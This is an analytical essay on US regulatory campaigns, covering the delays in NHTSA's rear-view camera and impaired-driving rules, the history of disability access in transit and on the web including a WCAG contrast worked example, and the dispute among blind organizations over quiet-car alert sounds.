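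NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), the rule that eventually followed, puts the toll of backover crashes at 267 deaths and 15,000 injuries a year. Cars and light trucks accounted for 210 of the deaths. Children under five, who made up 7% of the population, were 39% of those 210 people, and most were one year old. People aged 70 or over, who made up 9% of the population, were 29%.

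Congress also wanted to protect disabled people, but the records contained little information about them. In four years of data, NHTSA found that reversing vehicles had killed one pedestrian with impaired vision and injured two wheelchair users. Police had recorded another 12 victims only as "impaired", which could mean a disability or the wrong dose of a medicine.

### Five deadlines

The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act became law in February 2008, after the Senate passed it unanimously. It gave NHTSA three years to issue a rule that would let drivers detect people behind their cars, and left open whether to use mirrors, sensors or cameras. But if the Secretary of Transportation could not meet a deadline, the Act let him set a new one by notifying two congressional committees and giving reasons, which the department did four times.

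| Deadline for the final rule | Reason for the extension |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2011 | (Original deadline in the Act) |
| December 31, 2011 | More time for comments, a hearing and a workshop |
| February 29, 2012 | Many comments on complex issues |
| December 31, 2012 | Tests with more kinds of drivers and vehicles |
| January 2, 2015 | A search for crashes involving cars that already had cameras |

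NHTSA did not publish its proposal until December 2010, less than three months before the original deadline. According to the press notice *Court To Hear Argument on Obama Administrations Failure to Issue Auto Safety*, the department sent a draft final rule to the White House in 2011. The White House held it for 19 months instead of the usual 90 days or less, and the department then withdrew it.

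On September 25, 2013, Gulbransen, Auriemma, Kids And Cars and two other safety and consumer organizations sued the Department of Transportation in the federal appeals court in New York. They asked the court to order the department to issue the rule within 90 days. Public Citizen argued in *Coalition of parents and safety groups sue DOT over stalled auto safety* (2013) that even if the department met its latest deadline, the rule would have taken more than twice as long as Congress had allowed. In a newspaper column, Gulbransen accused the Obama administration of obstructing Congress's will.

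The court scheduled a hearing for April 1, 2014. NHTSA finalized the rule on March 31 (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*, 2014).

No judge ruled on the delay, and NHTSA gave a different reason for the timing of the rule. It had found only two suitable crashes involving cars with cameras and concluded that it would learn little more by waiting. The date still makes it hard to believe that the lawsuit had no influence. If NHTSA would otherwise have met its January 2015 deadline, the plaintiffs brought the rule forward by nine months. The agency estimated that the cameras the rule would add to each year's new cars would prevent 13 to 15 deaths, so acting nine months earlier would prevent about 10 or 11. Since NHTSA had missed every earlier deadline, the gain may have been larger. On the same figures, the three-year delay since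 2011 led to about 40 deaths or more, because fewer new cars had cameras in those years and the rule would have added more of them.

A lawsuit over delay cannot guarantee a good rule. Public Citizen's *In re Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety (truck driver training)* describes a 2002 suit over an overdue rule on training truck drivers. The government settled and issued the rule by the agreed date in 2004, but the rule required no training in how to drive a truck. The plaintiffs sued again, and a court sent the rule back to the agency.

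Regulators can also delay a rule after finalizing it. In 2024, NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking by September 2029. In November 2026, it proposed moving that date to 2031 because the technology had progressed less than expected (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

### What a driver must be able to see

The 2014 rule requires a view of an area 10 feet wide that extends 20 feet back from the rear bumper. To check this, a tester places seven upright cylinders in and around the edges of the area. Each is about 32 inches tall and 12 inches wide, roughly the size of a toddler. The driver's screen must fully show the five cylinders 10 and 20 feet behind the bumper, and at least a strip of each of the two cylinders one foot behind it.

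The image also has a minimum size. On average, the three farthest cylinders must take up at least five minutes of arc, or one-twelfth of a degree, in the driver's view. For a screen 70 centimeters from the driver's eyes, the minimum width is

700 mm × tan(5/60°) ≈ 1 mm

The image must appear within two seconds of shifting into reverse. Carmakers said this would be hard just after the engine starts, so NHTSA added a step to the test for preparing the car first.

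The rule doesn't explicitly require a camera, but in practice little else would meet it. Some commenters wanted a standard that left more of the design to carmakers. NHTSA answered that it had tested the cheaper options and they barely worked. Drivers with sensors often ignored the warning sound, or paused briefly and then kept reversing. Extra mirrors gave an image that was too small and distorted. Even with cameras, NHTSA expected to prevent only 28 to 33% of the deaths, because drivers don't always look at the display in time.

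Carmakers got the longest phase-in the Act permitted. They had to equip 10% of new vehicles with cameras from May 2016, 40% from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018, more than 15 years after Cameron's death.

### A rule that cost more than its counted benefits

To compare a rule's cost with the deaths it prevents, agencies put a dollar value on small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $91 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation used the $9.1 million figure in its 2013 guidance.

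NHTSA expected 58 to 69 fewer deaths a year once every vehicle on the road had a camera, which would take until about 2054. But it expected carmakers to put cameras in 73% of new vehicles by 2018 without a rule, so it credited the rule only with the cameras in the other 27%.

| NHTSA's estimates for the remaining 27% | |
|---|---|
| Cost per vehicle that already has a screen | $43–45 |
| Cost per vehicle without a screen | $132–142 |
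| Total cost per year | $546–620 million |
| Counted benefits per year | $265–396 million |
| Deaths prevented per year | 13–15 |
| Injuries prevented per year | 1,125–1,332 |
| Net cost per equivalent life saved | $15.9–26.3 million |

NHTSA counts injuries as fractions of a death when it calculates "equivalent lives." Even the lowest cost per equivalent life was well above $9.1 million.

These figures changed considerably during the delay. In a 2010 study, NHTSA had predicted that the rule would save at least 95 lives a year and cost up to $2.7 billion (Seetharaman, 2013, *Consumer Groups Sue the DOT Over Delay in Backup Camera Rule*). New data and driver tests lowered the estimate of lives saved, while cheaper equipment and voluntary installation cut the cost.

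The campaign may also have caused some of that voluntary installation, since carmakers knew from 2008 that a rule was coming. NHTSA ran a second calculation that assumed only 59% of vehicles would have had cameras without the Act. This raised the estimated costs to between $827 million and $924 million and the benefits to between $398 million and $595 million. The campaign might therefore have saved more lives than the main estimate suggests, but the balance of costs and benefits hardly improved, because each extra camera credited to the Act added to both.

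NHTSA justified the rule partly by benefits it could not easily convert into dollars. The victims were often too young to understand the danger, and the driver was frequently a parent or another relative. The agency argued that this imposed an "exceptionally high emotional cost" on families. The counted costs exceeded the counted benefits by $161 million to $315 million a year, or roughly $11 million to $24 million for each of the 13 to 15 deaths prevented. On these figures, the rule is worthwhile only if the uncounted benefits are worth at least that much. That may not seem excessive to a parent who has killed his own child, but NHTSA offered no evidence for any particular amount.

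The Act gave NHTSA a firmer justification for requiring cameras. Presidential orders require agencies to choose the option with the greatest net benefit unless a statute prevents it, and based only on the costs and benefits that had been quantified, doing nothing would have been better. Congress had ruled that out by requiring that drivers have a wider view behind the vehicle. NHTSA therefore had to show only that cameras were the cheapest way to comply, which was much easier. This requirement may have been the most valuable part of the law for the parents.

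### Have reversing crashes fallen?

Later studies suggest that cameras do prevent crashes. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 2017 that they reduced reversing crashes reported to police by about 17%, though most such crashes involve other vehicles.

Also in 2017, Keall, Fildes and Newstead compared reversing injuries with other pedestrian injuries, using 3,172 cases from New Zealand and four Australian states. For cars with a camera but no parking sensors, the odds that an injury came from reversing were 41% lower than for cars with neither, with a confidence interval of 12 to 61%. For cars with both, the odds were 30% lower, but the confidence interval included zero. NHTSA's forecast of 28 to 33% is compatible with both results. The records covered only public roads, so they excluded injuries in driveways, where children like Cameron died.

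Both studies measure the effect of cameras, not the effect of the requirement. If NHTSA was right about the market, about three-quarters of the benefit would have come without the requirement.

### The mandate to detect impaired drivers

Congress later ordered NHTSA, in November 2021, to require cars that prevent drunk driving. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which a mother founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter, had campaigned for such cars. Drunk driving is involved in far more deaths than the backing accidents that rear-view cameras are meant to prevent. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was over the usual legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all traffic deaths.

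The law gave NHTSA three years to issue a rule. The technology must work without any action by the driver, such as blowing into a tube. It must either measure blood alcohol or detect impairment from how the person drives, and then prevent or limit driving. NHTSA asked for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 distinct comments, but it missed the deadline that November. FOX 13's *MADD, families of drunk driving victims want NHTSA to move forward* reports that 10,000 candles stood on the National Mall as victims' families called for the rule. In September 2025, Dingell and Lujan (2025), two members of Congress, asked the agency for a new timetable.

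NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, gives none. According to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column critical of the mandate, the agency had not even proposed a rule as of late October 2026.

#### False alarms

NHTSA's main concern is accuracy. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and roughly 127 million of them involve a driver impaired by alcohol. Suppose a detector is right 99.9% of the time for both sober and impaired drivers. It would stop nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips, but it would also stop

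0.001 × 226.9 billion ≈ 227 million

sober ones. About 64% of its interventions would be mistakes, and a typical driver would face one about once a year. NHTSA's own estimate, "millions to tens of millions" of errors, is lower. The simple calculation may overstate the problem, because a breath sensor is more likely to misjudge someone just under the limit than someone who has drunk nothing. But NHTSA knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9%.

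Errors could also affect some drivers more than others. A system that infers drunkenness from eye movements or steering might misjudge drivers whose disabilities affect either, and an average accuracy figure would not show this. The consequences also depend on when the car reacts. A car that won't start may strand somebody, while one that stops in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

#### Privacy and the "kill switch"

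Opponents object to cameras that watch the driver and call the technology a "kill switch". MADD (2026) replies that the law does not authorize remote shutdown, tracking or the sharing of drivers' data. This is a good answer to the claim that Congress gave officials a switch, but a weaker one to worries about carmakers, because a law that does not authorize data collection does not necessarily forbid it. MADD has offered to work with members of Congress on stronger protections. Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024) adds that such systems generally do not store the images they analyze.

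The objections have had some success in Congress. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against defunding the mandate, IBTimes UK reports. But in June the House Appropriations Committee added a ban on funding the rule to a spending bill and approved the bill 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Under the amendment, the Secretary of Transportation "may study" the technology instead. The ban was not yet law in mid-November, when the Senate committee's spending bill was still a draft.

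### Why cameras came first

Cost does not explain the difference. MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year. NHTSA now values a death prevented at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives would be worth $141 billion, enough to justify spending about $8,800 on each of the 16 million new cars sold a year. Even if each of 227 million false alarms cost a driver $100, the total would be only $23 billion. A detector that worked this well would easily pass the cost-benefit test that cameras failed. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready* objects that there are more cost-effective ways to reduce impaired driving, but that does not show that a detector would fail the test. However, the estimate of 10,000 lives assumes a detector that nobody has yet built.

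The maturity of the technology explains much more. Carmakers were already selling cameras when Congress passed the 2008 Act, and NHTSA could put drivers in those cars and see whether they stopped. NHTSA has supported research on passive alcohol sensors since 2008, but no production car has one that can measure whether a driver is over the limit. An objective test is also hard to develop without such cars. NHTSA has built a device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but has no finished system to test with it.

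Opposition also matters, partly because the technology is immature. A rear-view camera adds a little to a car's price, but the driver stays in control even if the picture is faulty. A drunk-driving detector can prevent someone from driving, so sober drivers have reason to care about its mistakes. A working detector with few false alarms would remove that objection, but not the objection to being monitored.

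The legal remedy is also weaker for MADD. The 2021 law allows up to three more years if a standard cannot yet meet the general requirements for vehicle rules, including that it be practicable and objective, so NHTSA can argue that it has until November 2027. The camera plaintiffs sued a department that had drafted a final rule two years earlier and could realistically issue one within 90 days. A judge could also set a date for the impaired-driving rule, but that would not give NHTSA a working sensor. NHTSA finished the quiet-car rule almost three years late, so a missed deadline does not show that a rule is impossible. But its technical reasons for delay are much stronger for the impaired-driving rule than they were for cameras.

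## From civil right to technical standard: disability access

Disabled Americans who wanted to ride buses, and later to use websites, first won a general right against discrimination, then fought over the technical standard for meeting it, and have since relied heavily on individual lawsuits to enforce that right. By contrast, the parents who campaigned for rear-view cameras asked Congress for a specific protection, and NHTSA then wrote the test. The harm in the disability cases is mostly exclusion rather than injury. In a 1986 survey cited by Katzmann in *Transportation Policy*, 28% of disabled people without jobs said a lack of accessible or affordable transportation was an important reason they were not working.

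A right to access changes the argument about cost. NHTSA had to compare the price of cameras with the lives they would save, whereas a city or school that wants an exception from providing access to disabled people has to show that the burden on it would be excessive.

### Section 504 and the 1977 sit-ins

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 barred any program that received federal money from discriminating against an "otherwise qualified handicapped individual". Its 44 words did not define discrimination, so judges ruled in contradictory ways. Cone's *Short History of the 504 Sit-in* describes one ruling that a bus driver had done enough by stopping and opening the doors for a wheelchair user, and another that recognized that the steps kept such a passenger out. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) was the obvious body to settle such questions, but it argued that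 Congress had never explicitly told it to write rules.

Cherry (2001), in *Cherry v. Mathews*, recalls challenging that position while he was a research patient in a government hospital. National disability groups declined to join his lawsuit, and he paid the court costs from his veteran's pension. In July 1976, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in his favor, requiring HEW to issue regulations but setting no deadline (*Cherry v. Mathews*, 1976). The text was ready by the following January, but the outgoing secretary refused to sign it.

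The new Carter administration appointed a task force with no disabled representatives to study the text. According to Cone, who helped organize the protests, leaks showed that officials planned to weaken it. Under one proposal, the universities in an area could have divided accessible courses among themselves, so a disabled student might have had to attend several to complete a degree. The list of contested points grew to about 20.

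The American Coalition of Citizens with Disabilities demanded that HEW sign the existing text by April 4, 1977, and called sit-ins for the next day. If the coalition had waited for HEW to publish a weaker version, it would have had to fight each change separately. The Longmore Institute's *Virtual Tour* records protests at ten federal offices. The occupiers in Washington left after one night without food or access to medicine. In San Francisco, more than 100 people stayed for most of 26 days while churches, a machinists' union and the Black Panther Party brought food and other help. HEW's new secretary, Joseph Califano, signed the rules on April 28. Cone described them as "almost unchanged".

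Cherry thinks the protests delayed the signing. His lead lawyer was a friend and former law partner of Califano, and his legal team, which was working with HEW's reviewers, saw no sign that the rules were being weakened. Califano would have had to sign something eventually because the court had ordered HEW to issue rules, but the court had left their content to the department. Cone recounts that when protesters met Senator Alan Cranston in Washington, he raised the administration's objections to the unchanged text one by one. If her account is right, the administration did want changes, and the protesters probably preserved provisions that the lawsuit could not protect.

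### Lifts or a separate service

The rules established that an inaccessible environment could itself be discriminatory, but did not specify how buses had to be designed. Katzmann traces how the Department of Transportation (DOT) went back and forth between two approaches. "Effective mobility" meant getting disabled people to their destinations by any practical means, including separate vans booked in advance, known as paratransit. "Full accessibility" meant letting them use the same buses as everyone else.

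| Year | Federal policy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Local governments make "special efforts", which can be a separate service | DOT changed course |
| 1979 | Transit agencies buy accessible buses and rebuild rail systems | The transit industry won a court challenge in 1981 |
| 1981 | "Special efforts" again | Congress demanded minimum service criteria in 1983 |
| 1986 | Six service criteria, but no agency has to spend more than 3% of its operating budget | A court rejected the spending cap in 1989 |
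| 1990 | New buses are accessible, and agencies also run a comparable separate service | Still the law |

The dispute was mainly about cost. In 1980 Clark, in *Regulation Gone Amok*, predicted that Section 504 would cost taxpayers "many billions of dollars". That September the board of New York's transit authority voted not to comply. *The Handicapped and Mass Transportation*, a law review article, reports that the board weighed an initial cost of $1.5 billion against the possible loss of about $435 million a year in federal subsidies. The comparison understated the cost of not complying, because the lost subsidies would have exceeded the initial cost in less than four years. The authority later reversed its vote and asked for more time.

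The 1986 cap shows how a cost limit can undermine a right. A transit agency with an operating budget of $100 million could stop spending at $3 million, or 3%, even if its vans still failed the service criteria. The appeals court accepted that DOT could consider costs but found the 3% figure arbitrary.

Activists meanwhile pressured cities. According to Kemp's *Access to Public Transportation*, the grassroots group ADAPT formed in 1983 to win a national policy on accessible transit. Francis's *There Weren't Always Wheelchair Lifts on Chicago Buses* describes ADAPT's 1984 rally in Chicago and credits a legal complaint with getting lifts installed on the city's buses before any national law required them. By 1990, 35% of the country's transit buses had accessible features.

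The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of July 1990 required both policies. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* defines buying a new inaccessible bus as discrimination if the order was solicited more than 30 days after the Act. It also requires a comparable separate service for people who cannot use the regular one. In return, transit agencies did not have to refit their existing buses. DOT had already proposed requiring new buses to be accessible that March, after the White House decided to support the ADA, so it might have issued the rule without the statute. But DOT had reversed itself before, and after 1990 it could not do so again unless Congress changed the law.

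Transit agencies had resisted the lifts for more than a decade, but DOT estimated that they would cost less than the other part of the bargain, a separate service booked a day ahead. It put the cost of the lifts at $675 million to $735 million over 30 years and that of the separate service at $1.1 billion.

The share of buses with a lift or ramp rose from 52.2% in 1993 to 91.4% in 2002, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 1-8*. This is close to what the Act should have produced, given that agencies usually keep a large bus for about 12 years. If every new bus were accessible from late 1990, almost all the older buses would have been replaced by the end of 2002. The figures do not show how often the lifts worked or how many more disabled people rode.

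### The Access Board

A duty to buy an "accessible" bus has to be translated into measurements. A lift or ramp must be designed for a load of at least 600 pounds, and the space for a wheelchair must measure at least 30 by 48 inches, according to National RTAP's *Vehicle and Facility Accessibility*. DOT bases such requirements on guidelines from the U.S. Access Board, which Congress created in 1973 as an independent federal agency and which has about 30 staff.

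The Board has 25 members. Twelve represent federal departments, and the President appoints the other 13 from the public. The statute, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Architectural and Transportation Barriers Compliance Board* (2025), requires a majority of those 13 to have disabilities, which guarantees disabled people at least seven seats, or 28% of the Board. Seven members cannot outvote the other 18, but ANSI's rules for private committees do not require any seats for disabled people.

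The law requires the U.S. Access Board to write minimum guidelines for buildings, vehicles and some other products. In the usual process, described in the Board's *Access Board Rulemaking Process*, an advisory committee of interested parties tries to agree on recommendations. The Board then takes a draft through ordinary rulemaking, with 90 to 120 days for public comment. The final guidelines are not binding under the ADA until the Department of Justice or DOT adopts them. The ADA requires the Justice Department's standards to be consistent with the Board's minimum guidelines, so the department can take its time or adopt stricter standards, but it should not adopt weaker ones.

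Slow rulemaking can defeat the purpose of accessibility standards. The Access Board published its vehicle guidelines in September 1991, 14 months after the ADA became law. For sidewalks and street crossings, it convened a committee in 1999 but did not publish final guidelines until August 2023. DOT has since adopted them in part, but as of October 2025 streets and sidewalks still had no comprehensive set of federally enforceable rules, according to Streetsblog USA's *PROWAG Passed Now What* (2025).

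### How the web standard works

The technical standard for websites, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), came from outside government. It was written by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international body that develops web standards. A working group of invited experts and representatives of member organizations drafts the text by consensus. The group publishes drafts, responds to public comments and has to show that real web pages can meet the new criteria before W3C's members review the final version. Disabled people take part, but W3C has no rule reserving seats for them like the one in the Access Board's statute. W3C published version 2.0 in 2008, 2.1 in 2018 and 2.2 in 2023.

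WCAG consists of "success criteria", statements that a tester can judge true or false of a given page. One requires each meaningful image to have a text description, which screen reader software can read aloud to blind people. Another requires that people can operate the page from a keyboard. The criteria have three levels, A, AA and AAA. Laws generally require AA, which includes everything in A and has 50 criteria in version 2.1.

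Requiring testable statements limits what a standard can cover. WCAG warns that even a page that meets every criterion will not be accessible to everyone, particularly people with cognitive, language or learning disabilities. Whether a page is easy to understand is hard to reduce to a yes-or-no test. NHTSA had the same difficulty with the rising pitch that blind groups wanted for quiet cars, and dropped it.

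#### A contrast ratio, worked out

Text must stand out enough from its background for people with weak sight to read it. WCAG measures this by comparing luminance, or relative brightness, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. If *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter color and *L*₂ that of the darker, the contrast ratio is

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black on white gives 1.05/0.05, or 21, the maximum.

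Take gray text on a white page. A screen mixes red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255, and in this gray all three are at 119. As a fraction of the maximum, that is 119/255, or 0.4667. The light from a screen does not rise in proportion to this number, so WCAG converts it:

((0.4667 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.1845

For most colors, the next step is to combine the three converted values, with weights of 0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue, because the eye is most sensitive to green. In a gray the three values are equal, so the luminance is simply 0.1845. The contrast with white is

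1.05 / 0.2345 ≈ 4.48

Level AA requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 for text of ordinary size, so this gray fails. A gray at 118, which few people could tell apart from it, passes with a ratio of 4.54.

Like the size of a crash-test dummy, the 4.5 ratio reflects a decision about whom a product should protect. Older standards for computer displays recommended a contrast ratio of at least 3 for readers with ordinary vision. W3C's working group also wanted to cover people with roughly 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80 and means seeing at 20 feet what others see at 40. Research indicated that these readers need about 1.5 times as much contrast, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The stricter AAA ratio of 7 corresponds to about 20/80 vision. The working group assumed that people with weaker sight than that would use software that magnifies text or increases contrast.

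### How the guidelines became law

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers the federal government's own technology. Congress strengthened it in 1998 and told the Access Board to write standards, which the Board issued in December 2000. The Board convened a committee in 2006 to update them but did not issue the update until January 2017. The update adopted WCAG 2.0 at level AA, which W3C had published eight years earlier and would replace in June 2018.

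The Department of Justice took 14 years to set a web accessibility standard for state and local governments. According to its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the department first asked for comments on a web rule in 2010, asked again in 2016, dropped the project in 2017 and revived it in 2023. Its final rule of April 2024 required these governments' websites and mobile apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. It gave governments serving 50,000 people or more until April 24, 2026, to comply, and smaller ones another year.

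Four days before the first deadline, the department postponed both dates, to April 26, 2027 and April 26, 2028. The change took effect immediately, and the department invited comments afterward. It said it had overestimated governments' staffing and technology, and that generative AI in particular could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. Associations of schools and universities had asked for more time. The National Federation of the Blind had objected that the rule was already a compromise after 14 years of discussion, and that no government has to take steps that would impose an undue burden. The department answered that assessing and documenting an undue-burden defense would itself take effort away from fixing websites.

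The department's case is reasonable for small governments with few technical staff. The department is less convincing when it argues that governments cannot know what the rule requires because W3C keeps editing the explanatory pages linked from WCAG. It acknowledges that the rule adopted the fixed 2018 text, and the linked pages mainly explain how to meet that text. The department also conceded that during the extra year some disabled people would have to request accessible documents and wait for them. In July 2026 it was still offering governments a compliance guide, *State and Local Governments* (2026), so the requirement had survived. A parallel rule for recipients of federal health funding kept its May 2026 and May 2027 compliance dates when the Justice Department postponed its own, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*.

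Neither the 2024 rule nor Section 508 sets a standard for private companies' websites. The ADA prohibits businesses open to the public from discriminating, but the Justice Department has never issued a technical standard that defines what this requires online.

The European Union has gone further with the European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 28, 2025. It covers private services such as online shops, banking and e-books, as well as products such as ticket machines, but exempts the smallest service firms. The Act describes what users must be able to do and leaves the details to technical standards. The main European standard, EN 301 549, incorporates WCAG's criteria. National authorities enforce the Act, so enforcement does not depend on shoppers filing lawsuits.

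### What a million home pages show

WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, uses software to scan the home pages of the million most popular websites every year for errors that almost certainly violate WCAG at level A or AA. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) and WebAIM (2025) report the results.

| Year of survey | Home pages with detected failures | Average errors per page |
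|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* calls the latest figures a significant setback. But they are almost identical to the 2024 figures, so the improvement in 2025 may have been the exception. Little has changed since 2019, when 97.8% of pages failed.

Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) links the decline in web accessibility to the European Accessibility Act's disappointing first year. But WebAIM's February 2026 scan came only eight months after the Act began to apply, and most of the sites it covered are not European. Tracking pages country by country would be a fairer test. In early 2025, before the Act applied, pages with German web addresses averaged 47.8 errors, French ones 53.3 and Italian ones 62.2.

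Most of the errors are simple. In 2025, six types made up 96% of them, and low-contrast text accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on an average page. Many designers could remove more than half of their detected errors by using a darker gray for text.

Automatic checks miss many accessibility errors. The HTTP Archive cites a British government comparison in which popular tools each found less than half of the errors. Software can detect whether an image has a description but often not whether the description is right. WebAIM caught some obvious cases, such as descriptions that were just "image" or a file name, but a photograph of a cat described as "dog" would pass. Checking a home page also doesn't show whether a blind customer can get through the checkout.

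The failure rate can also make the web look worse than it is. A page fails whether it has one faint caption or 200 unlabeled buttons, and about a third of the pages in 2025 had ten errors or fewer. Neither measure shows how many people gave up.

### Lawsuits and access

The share of buses that were accessible rose from 35% to more than 90% within about 12 years, while at least 95% of popular home pages still fail accessibility standards. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a bus needs only a lift or ramp to count as accessible, while a home page can fail on any of dozens of criteria. The two products also differ in ways that affect enforcement. A transit agency buys buses in large orders, often with federal money, and each bus stays accessible for years if mechanics maintain it. A website can become inaccessible again with the next update, which no official has to approve.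 Enforcement therefore falls largely to individuals who find a barrier and sue.

Critics object that these suits produce settlements rather than access. A plaintiff who wins under the ADA can obtain an order to fix the site and recover legal fees from the defendant, and some state laws add damages, with a minimum of $4,000 in California. A lawyer can use automatic checks to find defendants quickly, and a company may pay to end the case without repairing much. *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* (Nakata, 2026) found that the results of that month's cases depended largely on where the plaintiff had filed. The Justice Department defended its delay with an argument similar to the critics', saying that suits would waste money that governments could spend on compliance. It cited a Florida case in which a judge allowed a nonresident to sue a town over its website because he planned to move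 there.

The threat of a suit may also be too small to change what most companies do. Suppose it costs a shop $5,000 to make its site accessible and $20,000 to settle a lawsuit. If one shop in 200 is sued each year, the expected cost of doing nothing is $100 a year. An owner who looks only at the money will wait, so there can be many lawsuits even though few sites become accessible.

The reply to criticism of these lawsuits is that little else enforces the standard. The Justice Department is the only agency that can write web rules for state and local governments under the ADA, and it took 14 years to finish one. Federal agencies have had to meet Section 508 standards for a quarter of a century, yet *Federal Accessibility*, a November 2026 report from GAO, Congress's auditor, says in its title that they are "not consistently meeting" disabled people's needs. A government review that the U.S.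 Access Board (2026) summarized in March reached a similar conclusion. Earlier suits also changed federal policy. Cherry's forced HEW to write the Section 504 rules, and the 1989 case removed the spending cap for transit.

WebAIM's 2025 figures offer some support for a clear legal standard. Pages at .gov addresses, which American governments use, averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 37.2 for government pages worldwide, 39.8 for English-language pages and 71.2 for shopping pages. Part of the gap may reflect simpler pages or shared design templates. But .gov pages had fewer errors than government pages in general, which suggests that American rules or habits matter as well as the kind of site. The survey does not record which sites were sued, so it cannot separate the effect of the standard from that of lawsuits.

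These arguments favor changing the suits so that more of them end in repairs, rather than abolishing them. A settlement could require the owner to fix the barriers by a set date and let disabled users test the result, with part of the plaintiff's lawyers' fee withheld until the site passes. The owner could still pay and change nothing, but that would no longer be the easiest option for both sides.

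## Who speaks for a group and who pays

Disabled people who test a repaired website may disagree, as may blind pedestrians who judge an alert sound. A regulator that asks an affected group what it wants often hears from several organizations, each with its own members, donors and view of the problem. Organizations of blind Americans, for example, disagreed about the sounds of quiet cars.

### One alert sound or a choice of several

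The Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act let manufacturers give each car "one or more sounds", but NHTSA took this to mean one sound for each operating condition, such as reversing, so drivers could not choose between sounds. In January 2017 two associations of carmakers petitioned for a choice, arguing that no single sound would satisfy every buyer. They later suggested a limit of five sounds.

In 2014, the National Federation of the Blind (NFB) and the American Council of the Blind (ACB) joined carmakers in asking for a reasonable number of selectable sounds. In September 2019, NHTSA proposed allowing an unlimited number, as a United Nations regulation already did. In its Federal Register notice (2019), the agency predicted "no effect on safety", since every sound would still have to meet the standard.

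By then the blind organizations no longer agreed, as NHTSA recounted in its 2022 decision.

| Organization | Position on the 2019 proposal |
|---|---|
| NFB | Allow a "reasonable number" of sounds; the cost of certifying each one will keep the number down |
| ACB | Limit the number; sounds should be uniform, ideally like an engine, and owners should not choose them |
| Consortium for Citizens with Disabilities | The same as the ACB |
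| The Seeing Eye, a guide dog school | Require one standardized sound for all makes of car |

The ACB and The Seeing Eye found a gap in NHTSA's reasoning. The standard ensures that the sound is loud enough to hear over traffic, but a pedestrian also has to recognize it as a car. A sound can pass the test without suggesting a vehicle.

The NFB worried most that drivers would silence their cars. In March 2022, long after the comment period, the NFB and the carmakers wrote to NHTSA that people were sharing instructions online for disabling the alert. They argued that owners who disliked one sound would be less likely to disable it if they could pick another, and they brought up the limit of five again.

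Both concerns could be justified, so the better rule depends on which problem is larger, and nobody had measured either one. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 owners would disable their car's only sound, but just 10 would if they had a choice of sounds. If an unrecognizable car is as dangerous as a silent one, the choice improves safety only if fewer than 10 of the other 990 cars have a sound that pedestrians don't recognize.

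#### Why NHTSA did not count votes

NHTSA counted 52 commenters: four advocacy groups, two industry bodies, 45 individuals and the Perkins School for the Blind. But Perkins had sent a spreadsheet with 554 comments from its students, staff and others. Of these, 282 were nearly identical and asked for consistent sounds set by a national body, with no menu of sounds for owners to choose from. Another 57 made a similar request in the writers' own words. Another 117 asked for a consistent, recognizable sound or sounds, and all but eight of these wanted a single uniform sound. Most of the rest supported some remedy for quiet cars without addressing the choice of sounds.

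The result of a tally would have depended on what NHTSA counted as one vote. If each Perkins comment counted separately, the school would have supplied 554 of 605 comments, or 92%, while the NFB, a national organization, would have supplied one. Some commenters had also misunderstood the proposal, thinking that drivers could create their own sounds.

NHTSA dropped the plan in July 2022, mainly because it lacked data. The carmakers and the NFB had supplied no research showing that more sounds would be safe or would make buyers more willing to accept electric cars, and the agency had none of its own. NHTSA called the argument about disabled alerts speculative and noted that the most vocal critics of alert sounds wanted silence rather than a better sound. It also doubted that certification costs would limit the number of sounds, because no rule explicitly requires a carmaker to test each one.

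NHTSA acknowledged that the opponents had no substantial research either, but it chose to "err on the side of caution and safety". It cited "significant opposition" among its reasons, so the comments may have influenced the decision somewhat. Still, the lack of evidence hurt the supporters more because they were asking for a change. If the 2016 rule had allowed several sounds, the same lack of evidence might well have led NHTSA to keep allowing them.

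A listening test could have helped both sides. NHTSA could have adapted its earlier experiment with blind listeners by playing them a range of sounds that met the standard and recording how soon they recognized each as a car.

### Resembling a group and acting for it

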